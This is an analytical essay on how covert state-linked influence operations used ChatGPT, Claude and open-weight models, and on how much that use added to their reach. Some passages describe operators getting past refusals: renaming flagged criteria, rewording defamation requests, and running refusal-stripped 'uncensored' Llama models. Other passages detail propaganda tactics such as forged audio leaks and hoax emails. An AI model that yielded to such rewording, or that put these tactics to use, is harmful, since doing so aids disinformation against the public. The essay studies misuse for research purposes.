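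In the other case, a user whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had Claude write testimony about the war in Sudan for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. The speeches were not to mention the UAE. The same user compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE. Anthropic gave this operation a 3 because it also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms. If the testimony had influenced a few diplomats, that might have mattered more than anything the 300 accounts posted. Anthropic describes testimony delivered in a live session in its summary of trends, but says in the case study that it could not confirm this.

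The proposed framework would suit such cases better, but it requires information that investigators seldom have. Anyone can look up whether a newspaper printed a story, but finding out whether a diplomat changed position or a dissident trusted a cloned account usually requires access to private conversations and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. This is probably why Anthropic still used the Breakout Scale in September 2026, more than a year after pointing out its limits.

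### The record so far

The table below lists OpenAI's first five cases and its main cases since October 2025, followed by all nine of Anthropic's. "None shown" means the company found no evidence that a government directed the operation.

| Operation | State link | Use of AI | Distribution | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (May 2024) | Russian origin | Short comments, code for a posting bot | Telegram | 2 or lower |
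| Doppelganger (May 2024) | Russia | Comments, translated articles | Social media, own websites | 2 or lower |
| Spamouflage (May 2024) | China | Posts in several languages, website code | X, blogs | 2 or lower |
| International Union of Virtual Media (May 2024) | Iran | Long articles, headlines | Own website | 2 or lower |
| Stoic (May 2024) | None shown; Israeli firm | Articles, comments, personas | Facebook, Instagram, X | 2 or lower |
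| Stop News (October 2025) | Russian origin; probably a marketing company | Articles, video scripts | Own websites, X, YouTube, TikTok | 2, originally 3 |
| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | None shown | Translated articles, comments | Fake news pages, regional news sites in Argentina | Low 4 |
| No Bell (February 2026) | Russian origin | Long articles, posts | Fake news pages, African news sites | Low 4 |
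| Fish Food (February 2026) | Linked to Rybar, Russia | Posts, business proposals | Popular Telegram and X accounts | High 3 |
| "Cyber special operations" (February 2026) | Chinese law enforcement | Status reports; ChatGPT refused to help plan | Hundreds of platforms, by the user's account | None given |
| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Comments, images, login code | X and other platforms | None given; 1 or 2 by its description |
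| Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | Chinese origin; institution unknown | Comments, cartoons | X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Russian origin | Promotional posts | Front think tank, social media | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | Iranian origin; probably for hire | Articles, pitches, comments | About a dozen online outlets; social media | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
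| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Russian origin | Internal reports, forged leaks, audio scripts | Front research centre, hoaxes, news media | 5 |
| Central African radio | Russia | Scripts, contracts, forged documents | FM radio, Telegram, local outlets | 4 |
| Russian state-media desks | Russia | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | None given |
| Three Iranian institutions | Iran | Manuals, campaign plans, personas | Iranian and foreign platforms | 3 |
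| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE officials | Testimony, dossiers, reports | Fake influencers, front charity | 3 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | None shown | Headlines, stories, image prompts | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | 3 |
| LKM Company | None shown; French advertising agency | Articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites, X | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | None shown; Turkish firm | Voter targeting, account software | About 1,000 fake X accounts, fake news site | 2 |
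| MEK-linked network | None shown; exiled opposition | Impersonation, profiles, avatars | Own broadcasters, social media | 2 |
| Kenyan campaign | None shown | Tweets in batches of 50 | X | 1 |

Of the 21 rated operations, 11 got a 2 or lower and five got a 4 or 5. The Iranian articles and comments count as one operation, with the higher of their two ratings.

Producing a lot of content did not guarantee a high rating. Anthropic rated both the LKM network and the Malaysian platform 2. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles and supported them with more than 250 fake commenting accounts, but Anthropic found little engagement from real people. The network rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and some of its clients may have had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Malaysian platform used census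 data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and one request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not mean the same thing by a rating of 3. Nimmo's definition requires that real users on several platforms took up the content. Anthropic gave a 3 to the Bangladeshi operation, in which one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news for rural viewers. It did so because matching videos had appeared on several channels, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels. By the standard OpenAI applied to Stop News, the operation would be a 2. The UAE campaign's 3 also seems to be based largely on the number of platforms involved. Nobody outside the companies routinely checks their ratings, although outside researchers did correct the one for Stop News.

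OpenAI's ratings have risen over time. It rated none of the five operations of May 2024 above 2, but gave four of the seven it rated in 2026 a 4 or 5. Better models may now let operators do things that used to fail. Operators may also have moved from fake accounts to placing articles in news outlets, which raises the rating almost automatically, or OpenAI may have become better at tracing where articles end up. Twelve cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, so it is more useful to look at how the high-rated operations found their audiences.

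### How the high-rated operations found an audience

The Central African operation used a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, found that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts that sounded like a local journalist's work. The station broadcast them daily on FM, and local news outlets carried some. Anthropic linked the Russian speaker to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence branch.

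The user also managed staff with Claude, which wrote employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored staff articles against a rubric, and recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the scoring as political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. This probably let one person do work that would otherwise have needed several. But the station had been on the air for years before Claude existed, so its audience doesn't count as uplift from the model. The uplift is any improvement in the scripts over what the staff would have written.

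People linked to Russian state media also used Claude as a kind of sub-editor. They included a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a contractor writing for Sputnik's Spanish service and an RT employee. Anthropic found published items that matched their work with Claude, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and an item that was broadcast. It could not tell how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. Across Anthropic's nine cases, operations reached the most real people when established broadcasters carried their content.

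In the "No Bell" and "Bogus Bylines" operations, the model's writing mattered more. The user behind No Bell worked for a Russian-speaking manager who sent back edits and detailed comments. No Bell's Facebook pages did poorly, the largest reaching about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, but African news sites published its long articles. Bogus Bylines placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names between July 2025 and October 2026, using ChatGPT to polish them and to write the pitches to editors. One of the outlets that ran them had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk.

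NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) includes the best argument that AI made a real difference here. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. This seems plausible, because editors reject pitches in clumsy English and the operation depended entirely on editors accepting its articles. If so, the model increased both the number of articles and the number of people each one reached.

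The size of that gain is uncertain. Some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post without an editor's approval. The campaign could also have paid a fluent writer, since one person could manage a hundred articles in fifteen months, or fewer than two a week. The articles often attracted few comments or reactions, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). The same operators' batches of generated social media comments did no better, and OpenAI rated those only 2.

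Operators can sometimes get respectable text without AI by plagiarizing it. The International Burke Institute's website looked like the work of a serious think tank because most of its articles came from real scholars. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. The site attributed an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts advertising the site, and those got few views.

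### The one Category Five

"Dark Clark", which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed on 8 October 2026, has the highest rating in the table. It is named after "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center. The centre described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, but the operation mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, so the people behind the two highest-rated Russian operations may be connected.

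The rating of 5 is based on a hoax in Peru. The operators said in internal reports written with ChatGPT that in May 2026 they had emailed schools, posing as Lima's regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed many Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

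NPR links ChatGPT to the report about the hoax, not to the email itself. Even if a model did write the email, the operators could have produced a short message in Spanish without one. The hoax worked because the operators thought of using a dead nationalist to turn Poles against Ukrainians, and because schools trusted an official-looking address. OpenAI also warned that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. The news stories and the politician's response are real, but the operators' account of what caused them may not be entirely reliable.

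ChatGPT had a clearer role in the operation's forged leaks. The operators used it to write fake documents and scripts for audio clips. In one recording, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied it. Another clip imitated Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Imitating a voice used to require an actor or a skilled editor, so AI may have made a real difference here. But any such difference would come mainly from voice software, which several companies sell.

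OpenAI judged that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. It compared the Social Research Center to a fake news outlet run in 2020 by people linked to the Internet Research Agency. The ratings are consistent with this assessment. Nimmo's examples of Categories Four, Five and Six all predate models like ChatGPT, but he chose them to illustrate the scale, so they don't show how often operations succeeded.

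OpenAI also concluded from its 30 cases that operations that place content in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition, since any operation that appears in mainstream media scores a 4 on the scale. But the audience figures mostly support the conclusion too. Outlets with established readerships published work by seven invented journalists, while the fake commenters interacted mostly with each other.

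### What happened after ChatGPT refused

The case of the Chinese law-enforcement user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, is a rare one that shows what happened after a company declined to help an operation. The campaign went ahead anyway, and a later status report covered every part of the plan except the section on Inner Mongolia.

According to one report that the user asked ChatGPT to edit, 300 people in a single province were working on influence operations. Other reports described similar teams elsewhere. The user listed more than 100 tactics and wrote of millions of posts on Chinese networks. According to the user, plain-clothes officers also put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures as if ordinary people had made the posters. Operators abroad pretended to be American immigration officials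 to frighten a dissident. These are the user's claims, but OpenAI found activity that matched several of the user's other claims, including five Bluesky accounts, all created on the same day, that impersonated the dissident Hui Bo.

An organisation like this can use its own staff or Chinese open-weight models instead of ChatGPT. An account that posted five of the campaign's cartoons had labelled four as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models had not made them. One small sign that a better model might have helped is the campaign's main hashtag, which called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" in unidiomatic Japanese and reappeared in November in a more natural form. ChatGPT would probably have got the wording right at the start, but the corrected version did not find an audience either.

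The social media platforms probably damaged the campaign more than the refusal did. The user said the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The most-viewed cartoon that OpenAI found on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108 views.

Other refusals had similarly modest results. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Central African operation, so the user attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian platform's dossiers as material for political defamation, the operators negotiated milder wording. The refusals slowed people down and may have stopped the worst content. They did not end any operation in the reports, though an operation that gave up after a refusal would have left much less for investigators to find.

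### Which operations the companies find

Takedown reports cover only operations that someone detected, so the success rate they show could be too low or too high. Suppose 100 operations run in a year and ten succeed by reaching Category Four. If companies catch half of the other 90 but only two of the ten successful ones, they will report 45 failures and two successes, a success rate of about 4 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. If success attracts attention and they catch eight of the ten, the reported rate will be about 15 per cent.

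There is evidence for both kinds of distortion. Many of the operators in these reports were careless, so more disciplined ones may well be missing. The Iranian users named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude, and Linvill observed that the Russians behind Dark Clark were caught partly because they used ChatGPT for office work. On the other hand, Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from people already investigating the radio station, who might not have looked into it if it had no listeners. Anthropic also selects its most notable and novel cases for publication, so the typical operation is probably even less impressive than the table suggests.

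Each company sees only what people do with its own models. The operators behind Stop News made their videos with another company's model, and the No Bell user got images from Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an operation Anthropic exposed that year came from an actor OpenAI had already banned. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about someone who kept returning to its platform. When an operator uses an open-weight model or stolen weights, no company has a record of the prompts. The Chinese police teams said they mostly worked this way, and investigators learned about it only because one person used ChatGPT for editing.

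Social media companies, unlike AI developers, can see accounts and audiences but often can't tell how someone wrote a post, yet they have reached similar conclusions. In May 2024 Meta reported that several operations it had removed used AI to make text, images and video, and that this had not made them harder to disrupt, according to *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*. Meta also banned the Israeli firm Stoic, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. In December 2024, after a year of major elections, Meta wrote that generative AI had given covert campaigns only incremental gains, and that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated.

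Google's threat intelligence group published a comparable review of Gemini in January 2025. Influence operators used it for research, translation and drafting, and Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of that use. Google saw gains in productivity but no new capabilities. Because the Meta and Google reviews both cover the use of models much weaker than those available in late 2026, they are better evidence about early adopters than about what an operation could do now.

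Early disruption could also make AI look less useful than it is, if companies shut down operations that haven't had time to grow. Anthropic says it stopped LKM's network before it could build a real audience. But LKM's operators registered their websites in mid-2025, and the report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so they had several months and nearly 9,000 articles to attract readers with. Bogus Bylines lasted at least fifteen months. Early disruption is a better explanation for the Kenyan campaign, which was preparing for an election in 2027.

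The companies have an interest in how these cases look. Finding that operators used a model but reached nobody suits the firm that sells it, and a dramatic case advertises its investigators' skill. OpenAI had a more direct stake in its June 2026 report on Chinese campaigns. The fake accounts were campaigning against data centres, which OpenAI needs, and a related network was spreading false claims that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. OpenAI described the data centre debate as legitimate and said the operation did not appear to have shifted opinion. Its evidence on engagement is easy to check because the posts were public. But the company's interests may have influenced its decision to devote a whole report to two campaigns that almost nobody noticed.

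The most serious problem with using the reports to measure uplift is that they have no control group. In May 2024 Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said that none of the first five operations had relied on AI alone, and that AI had increased volume and improved translation but had not solved the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Nimmo had read the prompts, so his judgement was informed, but he had not measured AI's effect.

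Spamouflage allows a rough comparison over time. Nimmo placed it in Category Two in 2020, before it had access to modern language models. OpenAI rated it no higher in 2024, when its operators were using ChatGPT. The campaign against Takaichi in late 2025 resembled Spamouflage's earlier work and drew almost no engagement, even though its operators used open-weight models. Six years of progress in AI seem to have added very little to the network's reach. But platforms also got better at removing it over the same period, so AI may have helped prevent a decline. To separate the effect of AI from that of better enforcement, researchers need detailed data on one operation from before and after it adopted AI. They have such data for DCWeekly, a Russian propaganda site.

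## What changed when operations adopted AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news site, with a professional design, invented journalists and a steady supply of articles. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it was part of a Russian operation. The site had helped plant more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The site's thousands of other articles served mainly to make it look like a real news outlet.

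Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied how those other articles changed when the operators adopted AI. Until September 2023 the site copied stories word for word, mostly from RT, a Russian state outlet, and the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and replaced the source's name with its own. From 20 September its articles had original wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures matched stories that other outlets, mostly Fox News and Russian state media, had published the same day. One article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Later articles included stray model output about its instructions, such as to favour Republicans or be cynical about NATO. The operators also used the model to score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

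This analysis is the closest anyone has come to measuring AI uplift in a real operation, because the site and its apparent aims stayed the same and the date it adopted AI is known. The researchers downloaded the archive before the BBC's report, so the operators weren't yet reacting to exposure. The analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

### What DCWeekly gained

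| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day (busier part of the earlier period = 1) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mix of topics within an article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The last four rows compare June with October 2023. Each figure is a separate language model's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fitted the description. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could explain some of the change, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

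To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that divided each article among 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article is entirely about one topic, and rises as the shares become more even. The average entropy rose by about 55 per cent. But an average over articles is an odd measure of a site's range, because a site with half its articles purely about war and half purely about sport would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence that the range widened. The model could translate Russian reports and add a slant to mainstream ones, so the operators no longer had to find English articles with the slant they wanted.

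Wack and colleagues also tested whether the AI articles were less persuasive. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom they included in the analysis. People who read an article from either period agreed with its main claim substantially more than people who hadn't read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. DCWeekly had stolen its older articles from other outlets, so the study compared the AI articles with text that the operators had been getting for free.

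In terms of the decomposition, the study measured items produced, which rose by a factor of 2.4, and persuasion per reader, which barely changed. It did not measure how many real people read each article or how long the effect lasted. If b and d are the changes in those two terms, then

marginal uplift = effect before AI × (2.4 × b × d − 1)

If the share of readers who stayed persuaded didn't change and readers per article fell by more than 58 per cent, the site would have persuaded fewer people than before. The articles may also have helped indirectly by making the site's invented stories more believable to anyone who browsed it, but showing people individual articles in a survey can't test this.

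### Other explanations for the jump

A simple script could have copied far more than 94 articles a day, so speed probably wasn't what limited DCWeekly's output. The model most likely raised output by easing a shortage of suitable material. The site's old sources published a limited number of articles, and the model made Fox News and Russian-language reports usable too. If so, the model helped more by translating and slanting articles than by producing them faster.

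Output fell sharply in the two months before the switch to AI, which makes the effect of the switch harder to measure. To avoid exaggerating the gain, Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before the lull. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a sudden jump at the date of the switch, and found a significant one. But that test relies most on the weeks just before the switch, when output was unusually low. The operators may have been busy setting up the new system during the lull, or staff or management may have been changing.

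New money could also explain the change. DCWeekly's reported owner was John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury have linked him to the GRU, which reportedly paid for servers to run his language models. That spending probably came after September 2023, because the servers ran open-weight models and DCWeekly was using an OpenAI model at that time. Any earlier payments could have bought staff or software.

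Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out internal changes of this kind. Comparing DCWeekly with a similar site that never adopted AI would have helped. Wack cautioned that the results apply only to this campaign, but suspected that they understate AI's impact (Dolan, 2025, *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*). AI probably caused much of the increase in output, but the 2.4 figure comes from one site and may include the effects of other changes.

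### Operation Overload

A second before-and-after comparison comes from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign also known as Matryoshka and Storm-1679. It makes fake videos and images with the logos of real media companies, then emails fact-checkers asking them to investigate. The operators apparently want news outlets to publish the material even if they label it fake.

Gilbert reports in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* that researchers at CheckFirst and Reset Tech found 230 pieces of content from the campaign between July 2023 and June 2024, about 19 a month, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, at least 65 a month. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367 over roughly the same periods. Most of the newer pieces involved AI, and the researchers saw no sign of custom tools. They identified one product, the image generator Flux, which they believe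 made pictures of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. The operators also used voice-cloning software. One video altered footage of the French academic Isabelle Bourdon talking about winning a prize so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD.

This comparison is weaker than the one for DCWeekly. The switch to AI has no exact date, and the researchers could count only what they found. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* is the third report in a series, so its researchers had probably become better at spotting the campaign's work. AI also let the operators make several versions of the same story, which raises the count without adding new stories.

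Thirteen TikTok accounts got three million views before TikTok acted against them, but not necessarily from three million people. In a separate sample, some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which usually indicates fake engagement, according to *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD found that X removed 73 per cent of the campaign's sampled posts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20 per cent in the first. TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90 per cent. The campaign's Bluesky posts averaged less than one like each, and ISD saw no notable engagement from real users on the posts that stayed up.

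ISD suggests that the campaign may have become predictable enough to trigger automated moderation. If so, making more posts partly caused the loss of reach. Over the same period, the share of posts in English rose from 69 to 96 per cent, even though AI makes it easy to write in other languages. The operators seem to have been simplifying their work so they could post more.

The operators didn't use AI for the emails to fact-checkers. Gilbert reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients, whereas CheckFirst recorded just over 700 emails. The larger figure seems to be based on the assumption that every email went to every recipient, since 700 × 240 is 168,000.

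The campaign's best-known success depended on Elon Musk's audience. In February 2025 he reposted a fake E! News clip which claimed that USAID, the American aid agency, had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. The operation had been struggling before it targeted USAID, according to the headline of The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025). Cheap AI tools may have let the operators try more often, but the operators had little control over whether Musk would share a clip.

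### CopyCop and Storm-1516

After the BBC exposed DCWeekly, the people behind it quickly built similar sites. Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop or Storm-1516, while other researchers use Storm-1516 for the whole operation and CopyCop for its websites. According to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. Recorded Future (2024) noted that Dougan said that year that he owned the new American sites but denied they were part of a Russian operation.

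CopyCop created more than 300 sites in 2025, including at least 141 that posed as French news outlets, and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Most of the new sites probably reached almost nobody. Of 35 American sites that the network registered in January 2025, 29 had only republished rewritten news, and Recorded Future found no mention of them on social media. In June 2024, Recorded Future had found that the network's AI-written articles got little to no amplification, and that humans had probably written its targeted stories.

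The targeted stories do much better. They rely on forged documents, deepfakes and supposed whistleblowers, and pro-Russian influencers promote them. Recorded Future routinely puts them in Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale, and occasionally in Five. JD Vance repeated one, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. VIGINUM documented 77 Storm-1516 operations between about August 2023 and 5 March 2025, or about four a month, few enough for a small team to write by hand.

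AI may be more useful for making the videos. Microsoft counted over 1,000 AI-generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first three months of 2026, or more than ten a day, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. One post with an invented story about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, got at least 2.3 million views. It is hard to tell how much the tools added without a similar count of videos from before the operators used AI. Actors and video editors could make a few such clips, but probably couldn't match that daily rate at a reasonable cost.

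### Tracing the text to a model

Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop very likely writes its articles with "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. These versions have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The most likely candidates, Dolphin and Lexi, have about eight billion parameters, so they can run on a good home computer.

Several clues suggest the model was Llama. Dougan described using an uncensored Llama model at a round table in Moscow in January 2025. During an interview with French media, his screen showed code for running language models locally. One article contained leftover model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to Llama 3's actual cutoff of March 2023. Models often give the wrong cutoff date, so that clue is weak by itself.

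Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested this attribution on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. They compared the articles with 2,385 human-written ones from the group that owns the newspaper *Ouest-France*. Their method, called RAIDAR, relies on the tendency of language models to make fewer changes when they rewrite machine-written text than when they rewrite human text. The researchers gave each article to a model with seven different instructions, such as "Polish this text in French", and scored how similar each rewrite was to the original:

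similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

If it takes 100 edits to turn a 1,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length, the similarity is 0.9. If Llama wrote the propaganda, its rewrites should change the propaganda less than they change the newspaper articles.

All three Llama models passed this test, but so did Mistral, a French open-weight model, and Zephyr, a version of Mistral. The effect was strongest for Mistral, which nobody had suspected. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the propaganda more than the newspaper articles. The results are therefore consistent with the operators having used Llama 3 but don't single it out, and Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators may have used Mistral models too.

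The propaganda and newspaper articles differed in style and sourcing, which could affect how much a model changes them. All seven models tested were small, with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, so the test can't show whether a much larger model would have fitted better. Given the test results and Dougan's own statements, Llama 3 was probably used for at least some of the propaganda articles, but the exact version remains uncertain.

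There is much less doubt that a language model wrote the articles. The researchers found traces of the model's instructions, or other signs of its use, in 238 articles (about 9 per cent of the total) on 50 of the 84 sites. These figures are approximate because the researchers used another AI model to find the traces and didn't check its results against human judgements. One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, began with a ten-point checklist generated by the model, which stated that the text condemned Emmanuel Macron and Zelenskyy and praised Vladimir Putin, and that references to other media had been removed. The same article then included a statement opposing conspiracy theories, which undermined its propaganda. Other articles mixed French and English.

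Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of these mistakes. A stronger model would probably have avoided most of them and made the sites harder to identify.

### GoLaxy: what it built and what it planned

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company spun off from a state research institute, describe plans much more ambitious than rewriting news. The planned "Smart Propaganda System", known as GoPro, would profile people on social media and use AI personas to influence them. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found the documents, which run to 399 pages according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

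In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was already running operations of this kind. Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious in *Outsourcing Influence*, which draws on the documents, company websites and procurement records. Ohlberg describes a firm that has sold software for monitoring public opinion since at least 2009, and this part of the business clearly exists. Defense One (2025) reported that GoLaxy had also collected data on Americans, including 117 members of Congress.

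The automated propaganda was less advanced. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy's systems to comment, repost and like posts without human help seemed to be mostly in testing. The fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. The documents describe influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but not how many people they reached. Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, writes only that the firm "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. Like the Russian Social Design Agency, GoLaxy had a commercial reason to exaggerate its abilities.

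GoLaxy used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to help create its personas, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Ohlberg thinks such models are especially useful to Chinese firms abroad, which have too few staff with good foreign-language skills. This is probably the strongest case for AI having an advantage over human writers, and an open-weight model can provide that advantage.

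### Do operators need the strongest model?

None of these operations is known to have relied on the best language model of its day. DCWeekly's notice named GPT-3 six months after OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, though the version a model gives for itself is often wrong. CopyCop used small Llama models in 2025, when anyone could download better ones. Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia, and asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain them on. He seems to have cared more about getting a compliant model than a more capable one.

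Better prose adds little to a site that few people read and that exists mainly to look busy. If investigators expose the site, its operators can register another. CopyCop kept publishing articles with obvious mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes did the operation little harm. If an open-weight model is good enough for this work, operators would gain little by stealing a frontier model.

But the known cases probably overstate how often operators use weak models, because investigators can identify a weak model from its mistakes, such as instructions left in articles, which a better model may not make. Most of these cases also involve rewriting text, not the harder work of running many accounts without supervision, which GoLaxy apparently hadn't managed with DeepSeek-R1. Models have since become much better at working on their own, so a stronger one might now let a firm with GoLaxy's plans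 carry them out.

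## What persuasion experiments show

DCWeekly and CopyCop managed with weak language models, but nobody has measured whether a stronger one would have convinced more of their readers. Researchers can test this kind of question by paying people to read AI propaganda or argue with a chatbot, and measuring how far their opinions move. Such experiments estimate persuasion per person much better than studies of real campaigns do, but they can't estimate how many people a campaign would reach, because the participants are paid to take part.

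### How to read a persuasion effect

Most of these experiments share a design. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, often from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to a conversation in which an AI argues for the statement, and the rest to a control group that typically chats with an AI about something else. Everyone then rates the statement again:

persuasion effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

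Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should start out alike, and a difference at the end should come from the persuasion. They can make the estimate more precise by adjusting for each person's first rating.

The units are easy to confuse. An effect of ten points on a 0–100 scale means that people moved ten points on average, which many people can do without changing sides. An effect of ten percentage points on a yes-or-no measure means that ten more people in every hundred agree. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report the effect of one persuasive conversation both ways. It moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100. The same conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points on whether people supported a specific proposal.

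### Propaganda articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared AI text with real covert propaganda in a survey of 8,221 American adults in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The real propaganda was six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian. One article claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. For each topic, Goldstein's team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new articles.

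Among people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement was 47.4 per cent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point. Without them, agreement among GPT-3's readers was 45.6 per cent, not significantly different from the result for the originals.

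Improving the prompts and using only the best of the three articles on each topic raised agreement to 52.7 per cent, higher than for the originals. But the researchers chose the best articles after seeing how respondents had reacted to them. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or run a survey first. Picking the highest of three noisy results also exaggerates how persuasive the chosen article is.

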